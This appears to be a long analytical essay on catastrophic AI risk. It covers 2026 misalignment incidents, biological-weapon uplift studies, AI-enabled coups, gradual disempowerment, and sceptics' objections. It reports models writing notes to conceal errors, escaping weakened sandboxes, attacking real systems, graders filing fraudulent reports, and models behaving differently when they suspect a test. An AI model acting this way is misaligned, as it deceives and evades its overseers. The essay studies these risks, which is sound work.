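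Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote notes during its development reminding itself to conceal errors from users. An unreleased model wrote in its notes that it did not answer to "corporations or governments". That model may well have been imitating text from its training, which would make the statement less sinister than it looks. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, OpenAI called the notes "jailbreak-like", meaning that they resembled the prompts people write to make chatbots ignore their rules.

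METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases from across the industry in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception.

These incidents are good evidence for step 3, because leading companies were trying to build well-behaved agents and repeatedly got agents that broke rules. The models also acquired passwords, money and access because these helped them finish a task, which looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's cases this way.

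These incident reports are poor evidence of how often models misbehave. OpenAI cautioned against using its reports to estimate frequency, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four it had already identified, but most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar.

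The incidents also caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage that Carlsmith's fourth step requires. Anthropic found no sign in its cases that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face, which makes that attack the more worrying precedent, but they were still trying to solve a test.

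### Falling misbehaviour rates

If developers can train this behaviour away, step 3 fails, and so does the rest of the argument. There are signs that they can. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The fall was steeper in another test, in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This twelvefold drop between closely related models is the best evidence so far that alignment training works.

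A rate of 3 percent is still high for software that runs constantly. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and one task in a thousand offers this kind of opportunity, the company can expect about 31 breaches a day. Carlsmith also warns that training can fix the behaviour people observe without fixing the objective behind it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to tell only lies they won't detect.

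Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

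To see how much this could matter, suppose the same 96 percent applied to the sandbox test, and Mythos 5.2 misbehaved only in the 4 percent of scenarios where it did not suspect a test. Its misbehaviour rate in those scenarios would be 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78 percent. If suspicion made no difference, the rate in real use would be 3.1 percent. The 78 percent is an extreme case, not an estimate, because the 96 and 3.1 percent figures come from different tests, and a model that mentions a possible test may not act on that suspicion.

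Suspicion of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing in its reasoning that nothing was real. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. A model that is reckless only when it believes it is in a simulation would do less harm in ordinary use than its test results imply, unless it mistook the real world for a simulation, as Mythos 5 appeared to.

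Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5. Evidence from real use is therefore more informative than another low test score. Low rates of misalignment in tests of the successor are somewhat reassuring, but less than they would be if earlier tests had predicted how earlier models behaved.

### Learning from accidents

Engineers have made many dangerous technologies safer by studying failures, and AI developers could do the same. Misaligned systems would presumably cause small accidents before large ones, because weaker systems are worse at judging what people will notice. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously. Societies can also give up technologies that look profitable. Several countries cut back nuclear power for fear of accidents, and the world has largely avoided human cloning.

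The companies responded to the incidents of 2026. OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved how it grades their behaviour and extended its monitoring. Anthropic added tests modelled on the break-ins and set stricter requirements for the outside firms that run its evaluations.

But people can't correct a failure until they notice it. According to Martin, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face weeks later, from the victim. It also took months to discover or disclose most of its 19 cases. Anthropic found three incidents when it first reviewed 141,006 test runs, but missed a fourth because it had overlooked another set of runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach about the first three incidents had not detected the intrusions either.

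Others can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. Global News cites a Reuters report that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said this was because the episode did not amount to a security incident.

Trial and error can make the problem worse. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, who explains the Hugging Face attack by saying that when a scoring program fails to spot cheating, it rewards the cheating and so makes it more likely next time. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct although the model had bypassed the website's controls. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's AI graders itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

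Carlsmith gives two further reasons why warnings may not be enough. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people will detect, so visible incidents could become rarer while the underlying problem remained. Some developers may also recognize the problem and continue anyway for profit or advantage. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which governments have still not solved, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. OpenAI's position illustrates the difficulty. The company stated in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed "for much longer", but it did not say how much longer it would continue.

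People can learn from accidents as long as they are still able to respond after each one. They were able to respond after every incident in 2026, which is evidence against the view that the first serious failure will be impossible to recover from. But these incidents don't show that developers will fix the problem in time, especially if an intelligence explosion leaves only weeks between generations of models.

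### From intelligence to physical power

One objection is that intelligence does not guarantee power. Brilliant people seldom rule countries, and to overpower humanity an AI would need computers, money and some way to act in the physical world. Carlsmith, who considers this objection serious, points out that chip factories cost billions of dollars, experiments take time, and large projects are hard to hide. Outperforming the best individual is also much easier than outperforming governments that have their own AI. An escaped copy would need far more hardware than a home computer has.

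An AI could get people to do physical work for it by paying, deceiving or persuading them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading an engineer to sabotage a power station would be much harder than persuading someone to give to charity, but a system that could contact millions of people would need only a few to agree.

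Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not count on being able to switch off a superintelligence, because it could spread copies of itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems and use them as leverage. They compare human control over such a system to small children controlling an adult. The comparison is persuasive for superintelligence, but much less so for a system that is only somewhat better than people at hacking. The operators of that system would probably manage to shut it down, though it might cause terrible damage first.

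Humans could also lose control to many AI systems rather than one. Carlsmith observes that no one person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. Similarly, AI systems with different goals could compete with one another and still leave humans without influence, if they ran most of the economy and people could no longer do without them.

Carlsmith gave step 5 a 40 percent chance because a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of ending human control. By an estimate Carlsmith cites, Covid-19 cost the United States about 16 trillion dollars, and the country's institutions survived. To end human control, a failure would have to disable the response as well as do damage. Step 5 remains the least supported part of the argument because no event so far resembles such a failure.

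One objection to the last step is that a sufficiently intelligent system might discover what is right and create a better future than people would. Carlsmith replies that a program built to play suicide chess, in which players try to lose, would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, just because it became more intelligent. Rendall and colleagues add that a system could work out what morality requires and still not act on it. Carlsmith argues that any decision to share power with machines should be deliberate, not that humans must hold power for ever.

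### What military use adds

Armed forces could supply much of what step 5 requires. A misaligned system that controlled drones or ran a command network would already have weapons, while one used in a bank would have to obtain them or find people willing to use them.

Armies also want systems that are hard to stop. They protect them against jamming, hacking and bombing, and keep spare copies in case the enemy destroys the first. These precautions can make the systems harder for their own operators to stop, too. A drone that no longer uses its radio link is immune to jamming, but it can't receive an order to turn back.

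Military work resembles the conditions in which Claude behaved worst. Anthropic thinks behaviour like the four break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use because ordinary users don't tell the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its public models have safeguards that the test versions lacked. A military hacking unit would give that instruction and might well ask for the safeguards to be removed. Armed forces also regularly rehearse in realistic simulations. A model inclined to treat real surroundings as simulated could attack an actual foreign network during a crisis while reasoning that the attack was an exercise.

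Secrecy would make it harder to learn from such failures. OpenAI and Anthropic published at least some of their incidents, so other developers could look for the same flaws, but a defence ministry would probably classify its own. Competition between states is another danger. Rendall and colleagues fear that states will want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and that the states most intent on gaining power will gain the most influence. In that case people would deliberately build power-seeking into the strongest systems.

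In a war between humans and AI, some familiar defences would not work. Carlsmith notes that threats of retaliation need a target, and that an AI with copies in many places might not provide one. Biological weapons would not harm it. People would have advantages too, because the world's infrastructure is designed for human use. An AI that killed the staff of power stations and chip factories before it had robots to replace them would soon run short of electricity and hardware.

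Military AI in 2026 is still far from this, since systems such as Maven only advise people. Commanders have strong reasons to insist on obedience, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about a model that refused requests. For now, military use adds more to the risk of accidents and mistaken attacks than to the risk of permanently losing control. That would change if armed forces let agents run long operations with access to weapons and communications. If such use raised the chance of step 5 from 40 to 60 percent and changed nothing else, Carlsmith's original total would rise from 5.1 to 7.7 percent, and the total with steps 1 and 2 treated as certain would rise from 9.9 to 14.8 percent.

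## Catastrophe through misuse or gradual loss of human power

An AI system that does exactly what its operators want can still contribute to a catastrophe. Terrorists could use it to make a biological weapon, and a president or general could use it to seize power. Governments and companies could also hand over so much work to AI that they no longer depended on the public. Solving misalignment would not prevent any of this, and it could make a seizure of power easier because the AI would reliably obey the person attempting it.

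### Biological weapons

A small group would find it very hard to kill 10 million people with bombs or drones, but a pathogen multiplies on its own. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and the true toll was probably at least twice that.

How much AI adds to the danger depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with ordinary sources such as search engines and textbooks. A chatbot's answer may be alarming but provide no uplift if it only repeats a textbook. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group AI and another only the internet, then comparing how well the groups do.

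AI greatly improves novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) set hard biology problems for 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so more skilful users would probably have gained more. Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

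AI assistance had a much smaller effect in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete five tasks without instruction. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Of the 77 novices who could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, four (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) of the 76 who had only the internet.

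The AI group did get further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. A huge effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish no effect from a doubling of the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

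A reanalysis makes the result less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examines the chat logs and notebooks from one of the tasks. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made the right choices on the computer and that only 12 of them (21 percent) then succeeded in the lab. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate in the lab may have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes. However, the 29 may have been the most capable participants, so good advice would not necessarily raise everyone to their success rate.

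People with some training may be a greater worry than complete novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Anthropic had 12 biologists with doctorates use its Claude Mythos Preview model for up to 16 hours to write a full plan for recreating a known virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would have made it fail. The plans had an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 in plans written with an earlier model, and even the best plan had two.

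### Are skill and materials still the barrier?

Sceptics point out that information has never been the main obstacle. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the skill needed to carry out complex procedures one of the main barriers for novices. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, and has to avoid being infected or caught by the police. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

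Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "laboratory skill" covers very different abilities. People can learn basic techniques in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Hong and colleagues' trial gives this view some support, since five novices finished the core tasks with neither AI nor a teacher. But they worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to work in secret, handle anything deadly or turn the product into a weapon.

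AI may also be weakening the harder part of the barrier. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models were up to 90 percent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Machines can also do some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully joined pieces of DNA, a routine procedure, without relying on a person's manual skill.

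Even a modest increase in the number of capable people could matter, because very few people want to cause a pandemic. Suppose one person in ten million would try. If 30,000 people have the necessary skills, the expected number both willing and able is 0.003. If AI extended those skills to 30 million people, the expected number would be 3. No current study shows an increase on that scale. The evidence suggests that the skill barrier still stops most novices, and that it depends more on the models' mistakes than it first appeared from the 2025 trial.

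### Safeguards against biological misuse

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, because its ideas are unoriginal and it makes mistakes that only experts catch.

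Anthropic protects such models with filters that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, limits on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. With these safeguards, it rates the risk of catastrophe from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible", up from "very low" for Mythos Preview earlier in the year. It also wrote that Mythos 5, released between the two models, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without its safeguards. Safety therefore increasingly depends on the filters rather than on the model being unable to help.

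The newest model has not changed this assessment much. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult research projects. Graders thought the same plans would have taken 15 working days without the model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Filters also hinder honest scientists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut blocked biology requests by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms, but kept its bar on virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model, according to Help Net Security, while vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos version.

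None of this binds people who use open-weight models, the best of which are only about three months behind the closed ones. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection tested whether it would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, would. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and that its results were not statistically significant. Comparing a new model only with the last one released is also a problem, because if every developer does this, each increase in help can look harmless while the total keeps growing.

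Controls on materials work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable but notes that it takes full effect only in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers. Terrorists are unlikely to have federal research grants, so the rule won't do much against terrorism unless Congress extends it to all buyers. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in public money and company commitments to use AI against biological threats.

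### Coups that need few people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Crowds blocked their way, many soldiers moved slowly, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

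Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check. Their argument has four steps:

1. To seize power and keep it, a leader has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials.
2. AI will become able to do most of their work, including fighting, surveillance and administration.
3. A few people may control that AI.
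4. Those few could then take power without persuading anyone else to help.

The third step could happen openly, if a head of state commissioned military and police systems that obeyed one person instead of the law. It could also happen in secret. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it had a chance to act on that loyalty. If that model helped build later ones, they might inherit the loyalty. Or the leaders of a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons and break into computers.

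A coup using military robots wouldn't require control of the whole army. Davidson and co-authors note that a few battalions have been enough in the past when other units stayed out of the way. A few thousand robots that reliably carried out orders could do the same, although the plotters would still have to run the country afterwards. Armies are a long way from replacing their soldiers, since military AI still mostly advises people. Machines also need fuel, repairs and electricity, so technicians could go on strike or sabotage them.

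Competition offers better protection, at least for now. Several companies have models of similar ability, so a plotter at one of them would face opponents with AI nearly as good. That protection would weaken if an intelligence explosion gave one project a long lead. Competition also does little against a head of state who already commands the armed forces, because control of the weapons matters more than the quality of an opposition party's AI.

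AI could also be a stronger check on the abuse of power than human soldiers. A frightened conscript may obey an illegal order, but developers could train military AI to refuse such orders every time. Davidson and co-authors want developers and governments to require this, to check models for hidden loyalties, and to give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. But it is hard to decide who should define an illegal order. If the company that develops the AI does, its executives gain a veto over an elected government, which is what the Pentagon feared in its dispute with Anthropic. If the president does, the safeguard fails when the illegal order comes from the president. A legislature could write the rules and courts could oversee them, but the courts would need technical experts independent of both the company and the president.

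History supports the first step of the argument well, and the second is plausible but unfinished. The strength of the case therefore depends on the third, which governments can still influence through the contracts they sign. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. It recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping frontier models available to many parties.

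### Gradual disempowerment

Unlike a coup, a loss of human power could happen without anyone intending it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. Votes and laws matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is much of the reason institutions serve people, and that AI could end it gradually through decisions that are each reasonable.

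The gradual loss of human power starts in the economy. A firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut its rivals, so they do the same. As wages shrink, more income goes to the owners of chips and data centres, and firms earn more by selling to one another than to households. About four fifths of American federal revenue comes from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. If most people earned little, the government would have to depend mainly on taxes from AI companies, and it would have more reason to look after those companies than to look after its citizens.

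People could lose political power in the same way. Ministries that use AI to write rules, assess benefit claims and answer complaints need fewer officials, which leaves fewer people who might object to a bad policy or leak it. Laws could become too complicated for legislators to understand without AI. Citizens would still vote, but they might get most of their information from AI systems and be unable to threaten a strike or tax revolt if the government ignored them.

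Ordinary people have historically had bargaining power because states needed them to fight. In 1918, after four years of mass war, Britain extended the vote to almost all men and to millions of women, partly in recognition of their service. A state that relied on machines to fight would not need to bargain this way. Fujimoto and Benz list gradual disempowerment among the risks that arms control for military AI should address. International rivalry makes this loss of power harder to stop, since a country that kept people in charge of every decision might fear defeat by one that did not.

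The three steps reinforce one another, and none of them requires an AI system to disobey. Companies that control more of the economy can lobby for rules that favour automation, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue and defence will find it hard to refuse.

### Can voters, law and ownership keep control?

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that people lose power when nobody needs their work. Most no longer work, yet they receive a large share of public spending in rich countries, and politicians are afraid to cut it. They keep their influence because they vote, own property and have legal rights. If nobody's work were needed, voters could still use elections to force governments to tax AI and share the proceeds.

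Oil states are a rough test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes on work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, though Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 with data covering a longer period. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put the money into a public fund now worth roughly 2 trillion dollars. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on taxpayers, if they are in place beforehand.

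Neither comparison fully rebuts the argument by Kulveit and colleagues. Pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of the shares that households own, so most people would depend on redistribution. A government with automated police could also stop enforcing property and voting rights.

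But the argument is weakest where it assumes that competition would leave countries no choice. States seldom disappear because they are inefficient, and whole countries have rarely been conquered since 1945. A rich democracy could accept somewhat slower growth to keep people in important posts. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation does not disempower people if they keep real decision rights, can replace the systems they use and have institutions able to change the arrangement. Gradual disempowerment is a serious long-term danger if AI comes to do nearly all work, but much of it would have to happen while voters could see it and still object.

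### Speed, reversibility and early signs

| Route | Speed | Reversibility | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Months or years to prepare, then weeks to spread | The dead are lost, but survivors can usually rebuild | Novices with current models succeed in laboratory trials; suspicious DNA orders rise |
| AI-enabled coup | Hours to months once the systems are in service | Very hard to undo if the new rulers need few people | Police or military AI answers to one office; officials remove audits or legal limits |
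| Gradual disempowerment | Years or decades | Fairly easy at first, harder as human skills and institutions disappear | Wages fall as a share of income; agencies cannot function without AI; election results stop changing policy |

Researchers can look for the biological signs now by repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with each new generation of models. A secret loyalty might produce no sign before a coup, so inspectors would have to check a system for one before a government bought it. A useful test for gradual disempowerment would be to have a ministry or army headquarters run for a week without its AI. If it couldn't, people would have lost part of their ability to take back control, even if they still had the legal authority to do so.

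A gradual loss of human power can also make a sudden loss easier. A parliament might automate the police and civil service over 20 years while keeping its full legal authority. If a president then declared martial law, few human officers or officials would be left to delay or refuse orders, and the country could lose control of its government overnight.

Measures that make AI harder to misuse can also concentrate power. Open-weight models make it harder for one group to monopolise AI, but they also let users bypass filters on biological knowledge. Restricting the best models to vetted users keeps those filters in place but makes a monopoly easier. Governments can reduce this trade-off by restricting narrow skills, such as work on dangerous viruses, while leaving general ability widely available. That will be harder if models become capable enough to work out the restricted parts themselves.

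## The case that catastrophic risk is overstated

Many people who think AI will change the world, including some leading AI experts, reject the idea that it could end humanity. Some doubt the reasoning behind the warnings, while others distrust the people who give them or the probabilities those people quote.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed alternative to the catastrophe claim is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and argue that it may transform society, but over decades and through people's decisions. They see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

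The case starts by splitting "intelligence" into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change the world around it (passage quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. A very capable machine without access to those things would have little power, and people decide how much access it gets.

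The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that intelligence and power are different things. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. But he was powerful because millions of people carried out his orders, not because he could outthink them all.

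But Stalin's career also shows that someone can gain power nobody meant to give. His colleagues made him general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, when the post looked like dull administrative work. It let him choose who got which job, and within a few years he controlled the party. An AI system that drafts a ministry's orders and decides which reports reach the minister would hold a similar position. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence alone does not bring power, but that is reassuring only if people are careful about what they delegate.

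The essay also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's later success at raising donations makes that prediction seem less likely to hold, although giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests.

### Slow adoption and an exception

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI affects society only when people use it, and that adopting it takes much longer than inventing it. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that reads X-rays better than doctors do. A company still has to turn it into a product, regulators have to approve it, hospitals have to buy it, and doctors have to change how they work. Each stage limits how fast the technology can spread, and the limits are strictest where mistakes can kill. This gives people time to notice and fix problems.

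The economic evidence has so far supported them, since AI has added little to American output. Fast progress in the laboratory doesn't refute the argument, which is about the long path from capability to effects. One model's quality shouldn't change anyone's mind about it either, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor criticized readers who had come round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them.

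The armed forces are a serious exception. The Pentagon signed its contract with Anthropic in July 2025, and seven months later American forces were using Claude to help rank targets in a major war. In between, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced an AI platform for the whole military and announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Few activities are more dangerous than choosing targets, but the limits that slow AI adoption in hospitals hardly applied. Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside in their essay because it has its own dynamics and much of it is secret, so their argument has little bearing on the risk of catastrophe through war between nuclear powers.

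### Defences that adapt

Slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, because an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They rely instead on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs called fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of unusual inputs to software until something breaks. Fuzzers find certain flaws on a scale no person could match. Governments did not ban them, and defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same approach to AI, with AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological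 attacks, they recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

They contrast this with nonproliferation, or trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that relied on restricting models would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models and later perhaps on research. If a cheaper way to train models then appeared, the restrictions would fail all at once, and society would have no other defences ready.

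This is a good argument for investing in resilience, but it gives less reason to expect that it will arrive in time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the upper hand for a while in the internet's early years, when a 15-year-old could take down major shopping sites. People could rebuild a website in a day, but a pandemic that spread before defences improved could kill millions. They also describe the American government as bad at the patient work that resilience requires, and call its record so far underwhelming. If they are right about the government, the danger is larger than it would be under a competent one.

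The economics writer Derek Thompson accepts their account of the labour market but not their view of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks what happens if they are wrong. He stresses that AI models develop abilities their makers did not expect, which makes it hard to prepare defences. That objection has some force, because developers could improve fuzzers to find known kinds of flaw, but OpenAI's staff did not expect their agents to attack Hugging Face.

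### What they make of the progress of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their general framework, but with an important condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by AI improving AI. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan had earlier treated self-improvement as covered by the framework. In July he took the possibility of a break seriously but was not very worried about it, because he thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

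An August 2026 essay, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, uses two case studies to argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. OpenAI's figures for October are consistent with this: its agents completed less than half of the short research tasks that staff gave them. But METR estimated that AI had by then roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The break with the past has not happened, but the process that Narayanan named as a possible cause has begun. The condition therefore matters a great deal, and we cannot tell from the framework whether AI will meet it.

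Narayanan and Kapoor are also less dismissive of the danger than many people who quote them. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan called existential threats a valid concern and said he was glad people were researching them. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues looked for points of agreement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that governments should prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. Armed forces are among the institutions most likely to let AI control critical systems by itself.

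### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about AI, but LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried at all.

One of LeCun's reasons is that large language models, which learn to predict text, will never produce humanlike intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict what will happen next (Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026)). In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that today's AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (inews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026)).

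The exception is broad. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so a system capable of original work in both might help to design its own replacement. Breaking into computers also takes mainly software skills. LeCun may well be right that language models understand the physical world poorly, which would limit what they could do with robots or in a laboratory. But this would not make AI safe in the long run if his company or another built something better. The argument that today's method cannot reach humanlike intelligence concerns when the danger might come and from which kind of system.

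LeCun also expects progress to be gradual and spread over many fields, so no machine will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity. He said in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is less dangerous than building jet aircraft. Jets are a fair example of a dangerous technology that people made very safe, through decades of crash investigations, independent regulators and the power to ground a whole fleet. AI has few equivalent safeguards so far, and LeCun opposes calls to slow AI development while others build them.

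LeCun said the agents in the 2026 break-ins were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes and that such incidents are "totally preventable". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, similarly denied that OpenAI's agent had gone rogue, saying that it had been given a task and had cheated.

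They are right that nothing in the incident looks like rebellion. But loss of control doesn't require rebellion. It can happen when an agent pursues an assigned goal by means nobody approved, as this one did. Better sandboxes would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but companies also sell agents to customers who want them connected to the internet. LeCun's explanation makes the technology look less sinister, but it also makes the operators look more dangerous, because if the leading laboratories fail to take simple precautions during their own tests, armies in a hurry may fail too.

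Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and thinks AI may already count as generally intelligent, calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people have picked up from films. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that he would rank it with an alien landing, and he named biological warfare and nuclear war as real dangers. But AI could make both more likely, so it could raise the risk of catastrophe even if no machine ever becomes hostile.

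### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

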